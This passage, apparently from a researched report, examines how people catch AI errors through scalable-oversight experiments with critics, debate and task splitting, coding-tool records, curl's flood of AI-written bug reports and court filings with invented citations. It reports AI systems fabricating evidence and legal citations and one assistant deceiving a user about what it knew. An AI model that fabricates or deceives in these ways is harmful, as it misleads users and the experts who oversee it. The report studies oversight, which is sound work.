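GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations. If it could do so about 95% of the time with the full scenario, roughly half of the right answers that people missed never came up in the conversation, often because people had described only some of the symptoms. In the other half, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition but people left it out of their answer. The models often suggested several possibilities, and users had to choose among them.

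Missed AI errors are therefore only part of the explanation. A user who leaves out an important symptom and then believes the resulting advice misses an error, but also helped to cause it. A user who ignores a relevant condition the AI suggested is closer to making a harmful override. A doctor would probably do better at both steps because they know which symptoms matter and which suggestions fit them, so expertise is also valuable for reasons that have little to do with spotting mistakes.

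The user may not have to supply that expertise. A model that asked where the pain was and when it started could recover much of what the user had left out, and one that ranked its suggestions clearly would leave the user less to choose between. But poor descriptions cannot be the whole problem. In *ChatBench*, people had the complete test question in front of them and could have given all of it to the AI, yet on most sets of questions they did worse with GPT-4o than GPT-4o did alone.

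A simple experiment could test whether people who use AI for medical questions struggle mainly to give the model the information it needs or to judge its answer. Researchers could show some participants a model's answer to the full scenario and have others question the model themselves. If the first group did nearly as well as the model, better questions from the AI would solve most of the problem. If that group still did badly, users would need help judging the answer.

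## Experiments in which AI helps the person who checks

Another AI system could help users judge an answer. If this help let a layperson catch as many errors as an expert does, safe use would need fewer experts, even if the errors became harder to notice. Researchers call the search for such methods scalable oversight, because it aims to keep people supervising AI systems that know more than they do.

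### Critics, debates and split tasks

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's output. Suppose a model recommends renewing the arthritis patient's daily methotrexate. The critic receives the patient's question and this answer, with instructions to find any errors. It might object that arthritis patients take the drug once a week. The doctor or patient reads the answer and the objection, looks up the point if necessary, and decides. AI code reviewers on GitHub work similarly.

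In a debate, two models, or two copies of the same model, defend opposite answers, such as a daily dose and a weekly one. They attack each other's case for a few rounds, and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that the simple version of debate assumes both models really will argue against each other.

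Task splitting breaks a hard judgement into smaller ones. A model might split a judgement about a patient's methotrexate schedule into three questions: what condition the patient has, how often people with that condition take the drug, and whether the old records give a schedule. The model answers the questions where its confidence is high, leaves the rest to the person, and combines all the answers into a recommendation for the person to review. This saves effort, but a confident mistake in one of the model's own answers may get little attention.

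### A test with 416 raters

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items included questions about whether a household robot should carry out a risky instruction and whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

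Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Both were right on 49.8% of the items, only the people on 12.7%, only Sonnet on 15.5%, and neither on the remaining 22%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78%.

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, and unaided raters got 36.7% of those right. This differs slightly from a catch rate, because the raters never saw Sonnet's answers. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with theirs would have corrected 127 errors per 1,000 items and introduced 155 new ones.

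Even so, these lay people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did on seven of the eight sets of items, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than they were. So a person can notice things an AI misses without being an expert or even being as accurate as the AI.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three of Sonnet's most likely answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions. The table compares the answers people gave unaided with those they gave after seeing Sonnet's. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

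| Per 1,000 items | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People and Sonnet both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only people right | 127 | 71 |
| Only Sonnet right | 155 | 107 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |

People corrected 20.6% of Sonnet's errors, down from 36.7%. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better on the items that Sonnet got right. With task splitting, the share of Gemini's errors that people corrected similarly fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that people were correcting far fewer of the AI's errors.

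When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another listed candidate was right, people who chose a listed candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items. In one of the most extreme cases, an AI assistant had given a user health information that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's favourite candidate was that the assistant had told the truth, and it argued only weakly for the correct answer. Two of the three people who saw these candidates chose the wrong one.

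Task splitting often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers. Splitting could also lose a correct answer. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about birth years, but the three people it helped each started from a different intermediate fact and reached a different wrong name.

In an earlier experiment, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting questions into smaller ones improved people's accuracy by 10 points on questions that required a web search and by 25 points on questions about long texts. It did not improve their accuracy at detecting deception. The model had split conversations by topic, for example into questions about gardening advice, and none of its questions addressed whether the AI in the conversation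 was behaving suspiciously. The 25-point gain is weak evidence about human checking, because the model passed only 0.5% of the smaller questions about long texts to people and most of the gain probably came from its own answers.

The help may not explain all of the drop in corrections in Shi's study. The researchers collected the helped and unhelped answers in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the comparison is observational. The helpers also could not search the web, although the models in the comparison could on two sets of items. On one of those sets, candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps because the helper was poor at that task.

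The raters came from an online pool and were not domain experts. Experts might have been better at resisting wrong suggestions. The researchers also chose items that were hard for models, and rejected sets on which a test model scored 70% or more. Sonnet's error rate of 34.7% is therefore much higher than it would be on easier work, where people would have fewer errors to correct.

### Debates before a human judge

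Debate has a better record with lay judges. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported an early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a text that the judges could not see, and debates between strong models helped the judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that when judges in Khan's experiments had a single adviser instead, they agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

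Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views about the disease. Each judge first recorded an opinion on a claim, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing one side. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

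Judges who recorded a correct answer before hearing an adviser argue against it still ended up with the wrong answer about half the time. In a debate, one side argues for the correct answer, which may be why judges were less likely to abandon it in debates.

However, the experiment was designed so that the adviser argued for the wrong side about half the time. The published figures imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would do better with it than with a debate if it was right more than about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 96% of the time, they would be right about 82% of the time, but they would be right 96% of the time if they accepted everything it said. Debate therefore looks most useful when an AI is often wrong or may be trying to mislead people,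 and much less useful when the AI is honest and usually right.

Recchia and colleagues' own experiment used a model that was right on 75% of questions, close to that break-even point. The 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, then talked to the model and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but neither group beat the model's overall score of 75%.

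The most recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. The topics were unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again did not improve it. When the researchers combined the judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

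This is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Flash, which Carro and colleagues tested as a judge, answered about 93% of the same questions correctly before reading any debate. A person who wanted the right answers would have done much better by accepting that model's answers.

Debate experiments also make the judge's job easier than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers know the right answer and assign a model to defend it. In ordinary use, nobody knows which answers to assign, and if both models share a blind spot, the right answer may never come up.

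### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The form of the help matters as much as the model that provides it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

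The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the AI's work and compared their accuracy on those 280 sentences. Some people saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages. When the AI's verdict was correct, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be chance, so seeing the evidence did no measurable harm.

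People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. A one-round debate made no difference in either case, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored it.

The evidence probably worked because it did not pass on all of the AI's mistakes. An AI can quote a relevant page and then draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who sees only the quotation may still reach the right one. But if the AI were nearly always right, people would probably make fewer mistakes overall with its verdict than without it, as lay people did with written explanations in the skin cancer experiment.

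Using the AI's verdict where it was confident, and the verdicts of people assisted by evidence elsewhere, gave 91.3% accuracy, better than the AI alone. This is the clearest case in these experiments of non-experts improving on a system that was more accurate than they were. The improvement depended on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between the AI's answer and the human one, which on average did 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was better.

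AI critics raise a similar problem, because they give the person checking an opinion as well as information. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may always defer to a critic that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

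A critic may also object to everything. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a researcher checked 100 reviews in which five models assessed flawed claims. Every review raised some objection, but 56 missed the actual flaw. If critics object to sound answers just as often, then with an AI that errs 4% of the time, 24 out of every 25 outputs they criticise will be correct. The reader would still have to tell real objections from false ones. That is easy when a quick search settles the matter, as with methotrexate, but otherwise it may take the expertise the critic was meant to replace.

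### What the person already knows

Help from the model that made the mistake can fail even when people have plenty of time. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers answers from GPT-4 and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. For each answer, half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it. Those who received the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one of the six would probably help, but often fewer than half would. People with little knowledge of the subject may have been unable to tell which ones to pursue.

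Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. The participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This strategy helps only while people know things that the model does not, so its benefit should shrink as models improve.

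The help people need also depends on how skilled they are at checking. Jain and colleagues later repeated their experiment after many of the fact-checkers had gained practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer measurably helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. These checkers had improved without becoming experts in the subjects of the sentences, so some of the skills an employer would hire an expert for may be trainable.

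None of these experiments compared AI-assisted lay people with domain experts checking the same output, so they cannot show whether AI help lets lay people check as well as experts. None of them gave people the same kind of help in checking increasingly strong models, either. The nearest evidence comes from games in which weaker AI systems tried to oversee stronger ones. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate succeeded more often in those games than the other methods did at the same gap in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

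## Records of how coding tools are used and reviewed

Records from coding tools cover hundreds of thousands of people doing ordinary work. Unlike participants in the experiments above, who were given tasks and asked to check the answers, these people choose their own tasks, decide how carefully to check the results and often pass them on to somebody else. The records also show that the person who checks the AI's work is often not the person who asked for it.

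### Expertise and success with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that 235,000 people had with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model, not a researcher, read each conversation and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

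The rating applies to the task rather than the person, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used that language counts as an expert if they can say which bookkeeping rules a program must enforce and notice when it handles a case incorrectly.

A session was a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the conversation contained at least one piece of hard evidence. The evidence could be passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user's confirmation. "Trouble" means clear evidence that something went wrong, such as a failed test or a frustrated user. The results in the table are adjusted for the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

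| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users, and experts did only slightly better. Occupation also mattered little. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Both groups became more successful over the seven months, but the gap stayed the same.

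A working knowledge of the subject, which need not be programming, therefore seems to be enough to get a program to work. This supports the view that stronger AI requires fewer expert users, at least for writing software.

The expertise and success ratings are not independent, because both come from the same conversation. A user who asks Claude to test its work scores higher on expertise and is also more likely to end up with passing tests, which count as evidence of success. This may explain why novices reached verified success only about half as often as the higher groups, but at least partial success only about a sixth less often. The non-programmers had chosen to use a coding agent, so they were probably more confident with technology than most of their colleagues.

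### Why a successful session can be unsafe

The delete button in the earlier example would count as a verified success, even though Bob could use it to delete Alice's notes. Like other usage records, Anthropic's data cannot show mistakes that nobody noticed. An expert who spots a flaw and complains may make the session look less successful.

Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Whether a program checks who owns a note is usually a decision about how to do it. The accountant would notice if a program applied the wrong bookkeeping rule, but might not notice if it stored clients' records where anyone could read them. The accountant's expertise may be enough for a program that runs only on their own computer, but may not be enough for a website that holds other people's data.

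Experts also have more to check. Claude wrote about 3,200 words in response to a typical instruction from an expert, compared with 600 for a novice. Much of this difference reflects the kinds of work they did, but among similar sessions, output still rose by 13% with each step up the expertise scale, or about 60% from the bottom to the top. Experts seem to hand over more work at a time, and the study does not show how much of the result they read.

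Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people in every occupation believe they can use it. It also benefits if people believe that coding agents do not replace expertise, since many worry about losing their jobs to AI. Its own model rated both the users and the results. But Anthropic published the instructions it gave the model and checked some of the ratings against automatic records, such as whether any code had changed. It also acknowledges that it could not see what happened to the code afterwards. Independent security reviewers could fill this gap by examining a random sample of finished programs from users at each level of expertise.

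### Novices write more code for others to review

The users in Anthropic's study mostly judged their own results, as did the experienced developers in METR's trial. In open-source software, anyone can propose a change, usually through the website GitHub, but a small group of experienced maintainers reviews it and decides whether to accept it. If AI helps more people propose changes, the maintainers have more to review, whether or not they use AI themselves.

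In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues at Tilburg University looked for this effect in the period after GitHub released a preview of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in June 2021. They studied 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft and 1,699 people who contributed to them. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C.

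The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that has a new tool with the change in a similar group that doesn't, over the same period. If the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, the difference between their changes is the tool's effect.

By this estimate, projects in the supported languages gained about 18% more new lines of code after the preview than they would have without it. For the same number of submissions, contributors also had to make 2.4% more follow-up changes before maintainers were satisfied. The next table divides people into quarters by how many commits (saved changes to the code) they had made before the preview.

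| Activity before Copilot | Change in commits | Change in reviews of others' code |
|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter | −19.3% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute more, and that core contributors, the most active quarter, wrote less code because they had to review more. Core contributors started reviewing code in about 5% more projects. The number of reviews they did also rose by 6.5%, but this could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 1% fewer reviews to 14% more.

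Even if the rise in reviews is real, it is too small to explain the fall in commits. The researchers estimate that each core contributor did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. To account for that fall, each extra review would have had to take as long as about 16 commits.

Part of the pattern in the table may have nothing to do with AI, because people who are unusually busy or quiet one year tend to move back toward their usual level of activity the next. Comparing core contributors with equally active people in the unsupported languages would remove this effect, but the study's published equations do not seem to do so. If some of the effect remained, we would expect a steady slide like the one from +43.5% to −19.3%.

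The tool, which suggested code as people typed, is also more than five years old and predates ChatGPT by well over a year. The researchers could see which languages people worked in, but not who used the tool. The study therefore gives an early sign that AI can shift work from novices to experts, but not a useful estimate of how much work today's coding agents shift.

### When an AI reviews the code first

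AI can also take on part of the review. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which reads a proposed change, comments on it and suggests improvements. A human maintainer still decides whether to accept the change. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 who did not, in projects written mainly in Python.

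After adopting the tool, maintainers reviewed about 10% more submissions, with about 14% more comments on each. Some of those comments may have come from the AI reviewer, but the maintainer still had to deal with them. Submissions from people rose by about 8% on average and those from automated accounts by about 5%. Human submissions jumped in the first month but later fell below the level of the comparison group, while automated submissions kept growing.

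Only 13 of the 119 automated accounts in the data were AI agents, and those 13 produced 1.7% of all submissions. The rest followed fixed rules, for example to carry out routine maintenance. The growth in automated submissions is therefore weak evidence of how much work AI agents create for maintainers. Submissions from human accounts could include any amount of AI-written code, because the researchers had no way to identify it.

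The AI reviewer seems to have sped up some decisions. Compared with a mixed group of human and automated submissions that the AI had not reviewed, open submissions from people that it had reviewed were about 4% more likely to be accepted at any given moment, and those from automated accounts were about 21% less likely. These figures may partly reflect differences between people and automated accounts rather than the effect of AI review. In another analysis, which accounted for length, AI-reviewed submissions of average length were about 16% more likely to be accepted at any given moment, but this advantage shrank for longer ones.

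It is less clear that maintainers spent more time reviewing. The study did not measure hours. Maintainers had more submissions and comments to handle, but submissions written by people added about 14% fewer lines each. If the average changes in number and size can be combined, the total amount of human-written code to review fell by about 7%. Maintainers may also have turned on the AI reviewer because they expected a busy month, which would make it look as if the tool had attracted the extra submissions.

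The study does show that faster reviewing does not guarantee a shorter queue. If contributors respond to quick feedback by submitting more, reviewers will spend some or all of the time saved on the extra submissions.

### The flood of reports at curl

The clearest example of AI creating work for experts comes from a single project, curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet. Its security depends partly on outsiders who report flaws. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, wrote that in September 2025 the project was receiving three or four reports a week. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them, and each report took them a few hours to several days.

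The curl project used to pay for reports of real flaws, which attracted people who sent in whatever an AI produced. Stenberg examines one such report in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the AI had made up the debugging session offered as proof. The payments stopped at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced that month in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

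Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says the fake reports were no longer a problem by April. Almost every report still involved AI, but most were now of very high quality, and about 15% or 16% described real security flaws, as in 2024. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who sent in junk, but AI was also getting better at finding bugs, and the project's experience doesn't show how much each contributed.

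Better reports did not reduce the work, because they arrived about twice as often as in 2025 and, as Stenberg notes, high-quality reports take longer to process. As an invented example, suppose an expert needs half an hour to dismiss a fake report and four hours to deal with a credible one. Ten reports take 12 hours if eight are fake. If the AI becomes far more accurate and only one is fake, they take 36.5 hours, about three times as long.

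But that work is also more productive. In the example, the maintainers spend 6 hours per credible report when most reports are fake, and about 4 when most are credible. The bugs existed before anyone reported them, and attackers can use the same AI tools to find them. As Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026), ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would leave users vulnerable.

In July 2026 the project stopped accepting security reports for a month. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that the maintainers instead took time off, reviewed new features that had been waiting, and returned to neglected parts of the code. This is more direct evidence than the Copilot study that checking can keep experts from other work, although it comes from one project and the maintainers' own account.

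Reports kept arriving in large numbers after the pause. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026) that about ten a day came in during one week in October. More people were also submitting AI-assisted code changes, sometimes with long AI-written explanations. Stenberg suspected that some of these contributors did not understand their changes. A contributor who doesn't understand a change cannot check the AI's work, so the maintainer becomes the first person to check it.

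### Forty-five findings from Anthropic's scanner

A batch of security reports in November shows why curl still needs experts to judge such reports. Anthropic runs a service that scans important open-source projects for security flaws, and curl had signed up for it. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed 5 of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no effect on security, 3 were not bugs, and 1 was completely wrong.

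Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% were right that it was a security flaw. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, which lowered the second figure. Even so, the AI was much better at finding bugs than at judging how much they mattered.

The report that was completely wrong advised the maintainers to replace correct code, which would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Someone who applied all the scanner's advice would have fixed dozens of bugs but introduced a security flaw. To avoid this, a person had to know how that part of curl was supposed to work.

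None of the five confirmed flaws was serious, and Stenberg was considering whether to leave the programme if later findings were equally trivial. Experts can spend a lot of time on AI output that is mostly accurate but barely matters. In an example from the security company Contrast Security, which Stenberg quotes in the slides, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers assess them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

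### More users and the same reviewers

These records suggest that AI can reduce the expertise people need to produce code while increasing the work for experts. Suppose 50 experienced contributors each send in two submissions a week, and four maintainers can each review 25, just enough to keep up. AI then allows 100 newcomers to send in one submission each. Only a third of contributors are now experienced, but submissions double to 200 a week. If an AI reviewer cuts the time for each review by 30%, the maintainers can handle about 143, and the queue grows by 57 a week. To keep up, they would have to cut the original review time in half.

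Requiring newcomers to be experts would shorten the queue, but it would also lose their useful contributions. Maintainers could instead limit how much each person submits. Since October, curl has allowed each contributor only two open submissions at a time, whether or not they use AI. This rule makes people finish work properly before starting more, and nobody has to test their qualifications. Companies that require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes can create the same kind of queue, and they can use similar limits.

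Projects can also spread the checking among more people. Under a policy Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), people now report curl's less serious security flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers a little longer to exploit each flaw and does not reduce the total work, but the security team no longer has to do all of it.

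The number of experts can also change. Stenberg reported in *Daniel's week* (21 November 2026) that curl had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record for the project. Fourteen had made at least ten changes, and five of those were newcomers. Many of the new contributors had used AI. At curl, AI may also be bringing in people who could become maintainers, whereas Bainbridge feared that automation would leave nobody with the experience to take over. So far, though, the new contributors have added to the experts' work, because Stenberg now spends more time reviewing what they submit.

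## Court records of false citations

Court records are a good place to see how well people catch AI errors when they have a strong reason to look. The next person to read a document in a lawsuit is usually the other side's lawyer, who may win the argument by finding a mistake in it. Curl's maintainers, by contrast, gain nothing from catching errors in other people's reports.

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier rulings, and each citation tells the reader where to find the ruling. AI systems sometimes produce false citations by inventing a ruling, misquoting a real one or misdescribing what it decided.

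### Five people who could stop a false citation

The drafter has the first chance to catch a false citation, but may not realise that AI supplied it. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting The Guardian, describes a senior British prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. The case apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. AI can also spoil a correct citation. MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* describes an expert witness's statement, filed by Anthropic, with a citation that matched no existing article because Claude had garbled the reference to a real one while formatting it. Checking citations before asking AI to tidy the document would miss errors of this kind.

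A supervising lawyer may read the draft next. Lawyers who file in American federal courts must make sure that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their filings. A lawyer who works alone has no supervisor, and most people who represent themselves have nobody to check their draft.

Once the document is in court, the opposing lawyer reads it in order to answer it, and may be awarded money for finding a fake citation. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that an Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. The judge's law clerk, who helps with research, reads the document next, and then the judge does. If they miss the error too, it can end up in a ruling.

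If each of these five people caught half of the false citations that reached them, only about 3% would get into a ruling. But this assumes that each of them checks as if nobody else had, and lawyers often don't. In ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, the lawyer Thomas Wilkinson says lawyers may once have double-checked an opponent's citations only if they seemed odd or supported an unusual point. Citations that AI invents rarely look odd. Cronkite News (2025) describes an Arizona brief in which 12 of 19 citations were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. Three of the cases did not exist, but their citations had case numbers and the initials of real judges.

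### Who finds the errors

Researchers have studied which lawyers file false citations and what those lawyers do after the errors are found, but no published study seems to record who found them. Accounts of thirteen American cases give a rough idea.

Opposing lawyers pointed out the false citations in six of these cases. One was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent American case, in which two lawyers filed a brief citing rulings that ChatGPT had invented. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that opposing lawyers in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* found 13 fake citations and 8 real cases with made-up quotations, and it describes a similar discovery in *LeTennier*. The other three are the Illinois case and two from 2026 that appear below, *Leiske v. Kidd* and a motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

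In five cases the court seems to have found the errors itself. Bloomberg Government reports that a New York judge discovered that five decisions cited in a motion did not exist. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, another judge looked up *Taylor v. Hott*, cited in an immigration case, and found an unrelated ruling about commercial arbitration. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which the court found citation errors throughout a brief, including nonexistent cases. In the other two, *Noland v. Land of the Free* and *Nuvola v. Wright*, the opposing lawyers had missed the fake citations.

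In the twelfth case, nobody objected until the appeal. In the last case, a Colorado lawyer noticed the fake citations before a hearing but did not tell the court, and later blamed an intern. Vaquill, which sells legal data, describes this case in a review of court records.

Thirteen cases are too few to give reliable proportions. Several come from articles about lawyers who failed to check their opponents' work, so the set probably overstates how often judges have to find the errors. It also omits false citations that a drafter or supervisor removed before filing, because those leave no court record.

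### When the other side misses them too

In *Noland*, a California appeals court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for briefs with fabricated citations and quotations. The court also found the appeal frivolous, which might have entitled the other side to its legal fees. It refused to award them because the other side's lawyers had not pointed out the fabrications, and had apparently learned of them only from the court. These lawyers had the training, the duty and a financial reason to check. Perhaps the appeal was so weak that they could answer it without reading the cases.

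The judge in *Nuvola* complained that a court "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases. ABA Journal describes a California dispute over a pet dog in which a woman's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing to share custody. The man's lawyer replied without noticing they were fake, then drafted a proposed order that cited them too. The trial court also missed the fake citations and adopted the order.

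The man then appealed, complaining that the court had relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that the court had erred but refused to help him, because his own lawyer had submitted the order without checking it. Two lawyers and a judge had missed the fake cases in the order, though a quick search could have revealed them.

Judges can also introduce errors. Bloomberg Government reports that in 2025 the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings produced partly with AI. Fewer people are left to catch a judge's error, since only the parties and, on appeal, a higher court would check the ruling.

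Citation errors can also get past a large firm's formal safeguards. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an emergency motion by Sullivan & Cromwell that contained several. The firm had detailed AI policies and training requirements, but told the court that its staff had not followed the policies. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell then carried out a thorough review and reported errors in earlier filings, which might have gone unnoticed if Boies Schiller had not checked the motion.

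### The count and the trend

The main record of these cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It does not try to list every fake citation.

The database had 712 decisions in late December 2025 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, but new cases are becoming less frequent. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

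Some of the fall may disappear as more decisions are added to the database. Between 10 October and 23 November it grew by 150 cases, but only 117 of all its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older decisions. Still, it would take a very large number of late additions to turn the fall into a rise. Judges may also have stopped writing about errors that now seem routine, and higher fines may have made lawyers more careful.

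Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected cases as self-represented, 18 as involving lawyers, and 18 as mixed or unclear.

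Self-represented people account for a growing share of the cases on Charlotin's list. In 2025, the law firm MBHB counted 62 self-represented people and 59 lawyers in 129 cases worldwide. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that by April 2026 the list had 1,345 cases, of which 803 involved self-represented people, 509 involved lawyers and 16 involved judges.

These figures do not show that lawyers make fewer errors per filing, and Lee gives the same warning about the British figures. MBHB notes that 27% of American federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 involved someone without a lawyer. Self-represented people appear in the database about twice as often as their share of those cases suggests. They may be worse at checking, but they may also use AI more often. The database includes state courts too, where the share of people without lawyers may be different.

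### Three kinds of error

The expertise needed to catch a false citation depends on what is wrong with it. In an invented example, a tenant's brief cites *Smith v. Jones* to argue that landlords must return a deposit within 30 days.

- **The case does not exist.** Anyone with a good legal database can find this out by searching for it.
- **The case exists, but the quotation is false.** Anyone who opens the ruling can search for the quoted words.
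- **The case and the quotation are real, but the case does not support the point.** The quoted sentence might come from a dissenting judge, or the ruling might apply only to commercial leases. The reader has to understand the ruling, which often takes a lawyer.

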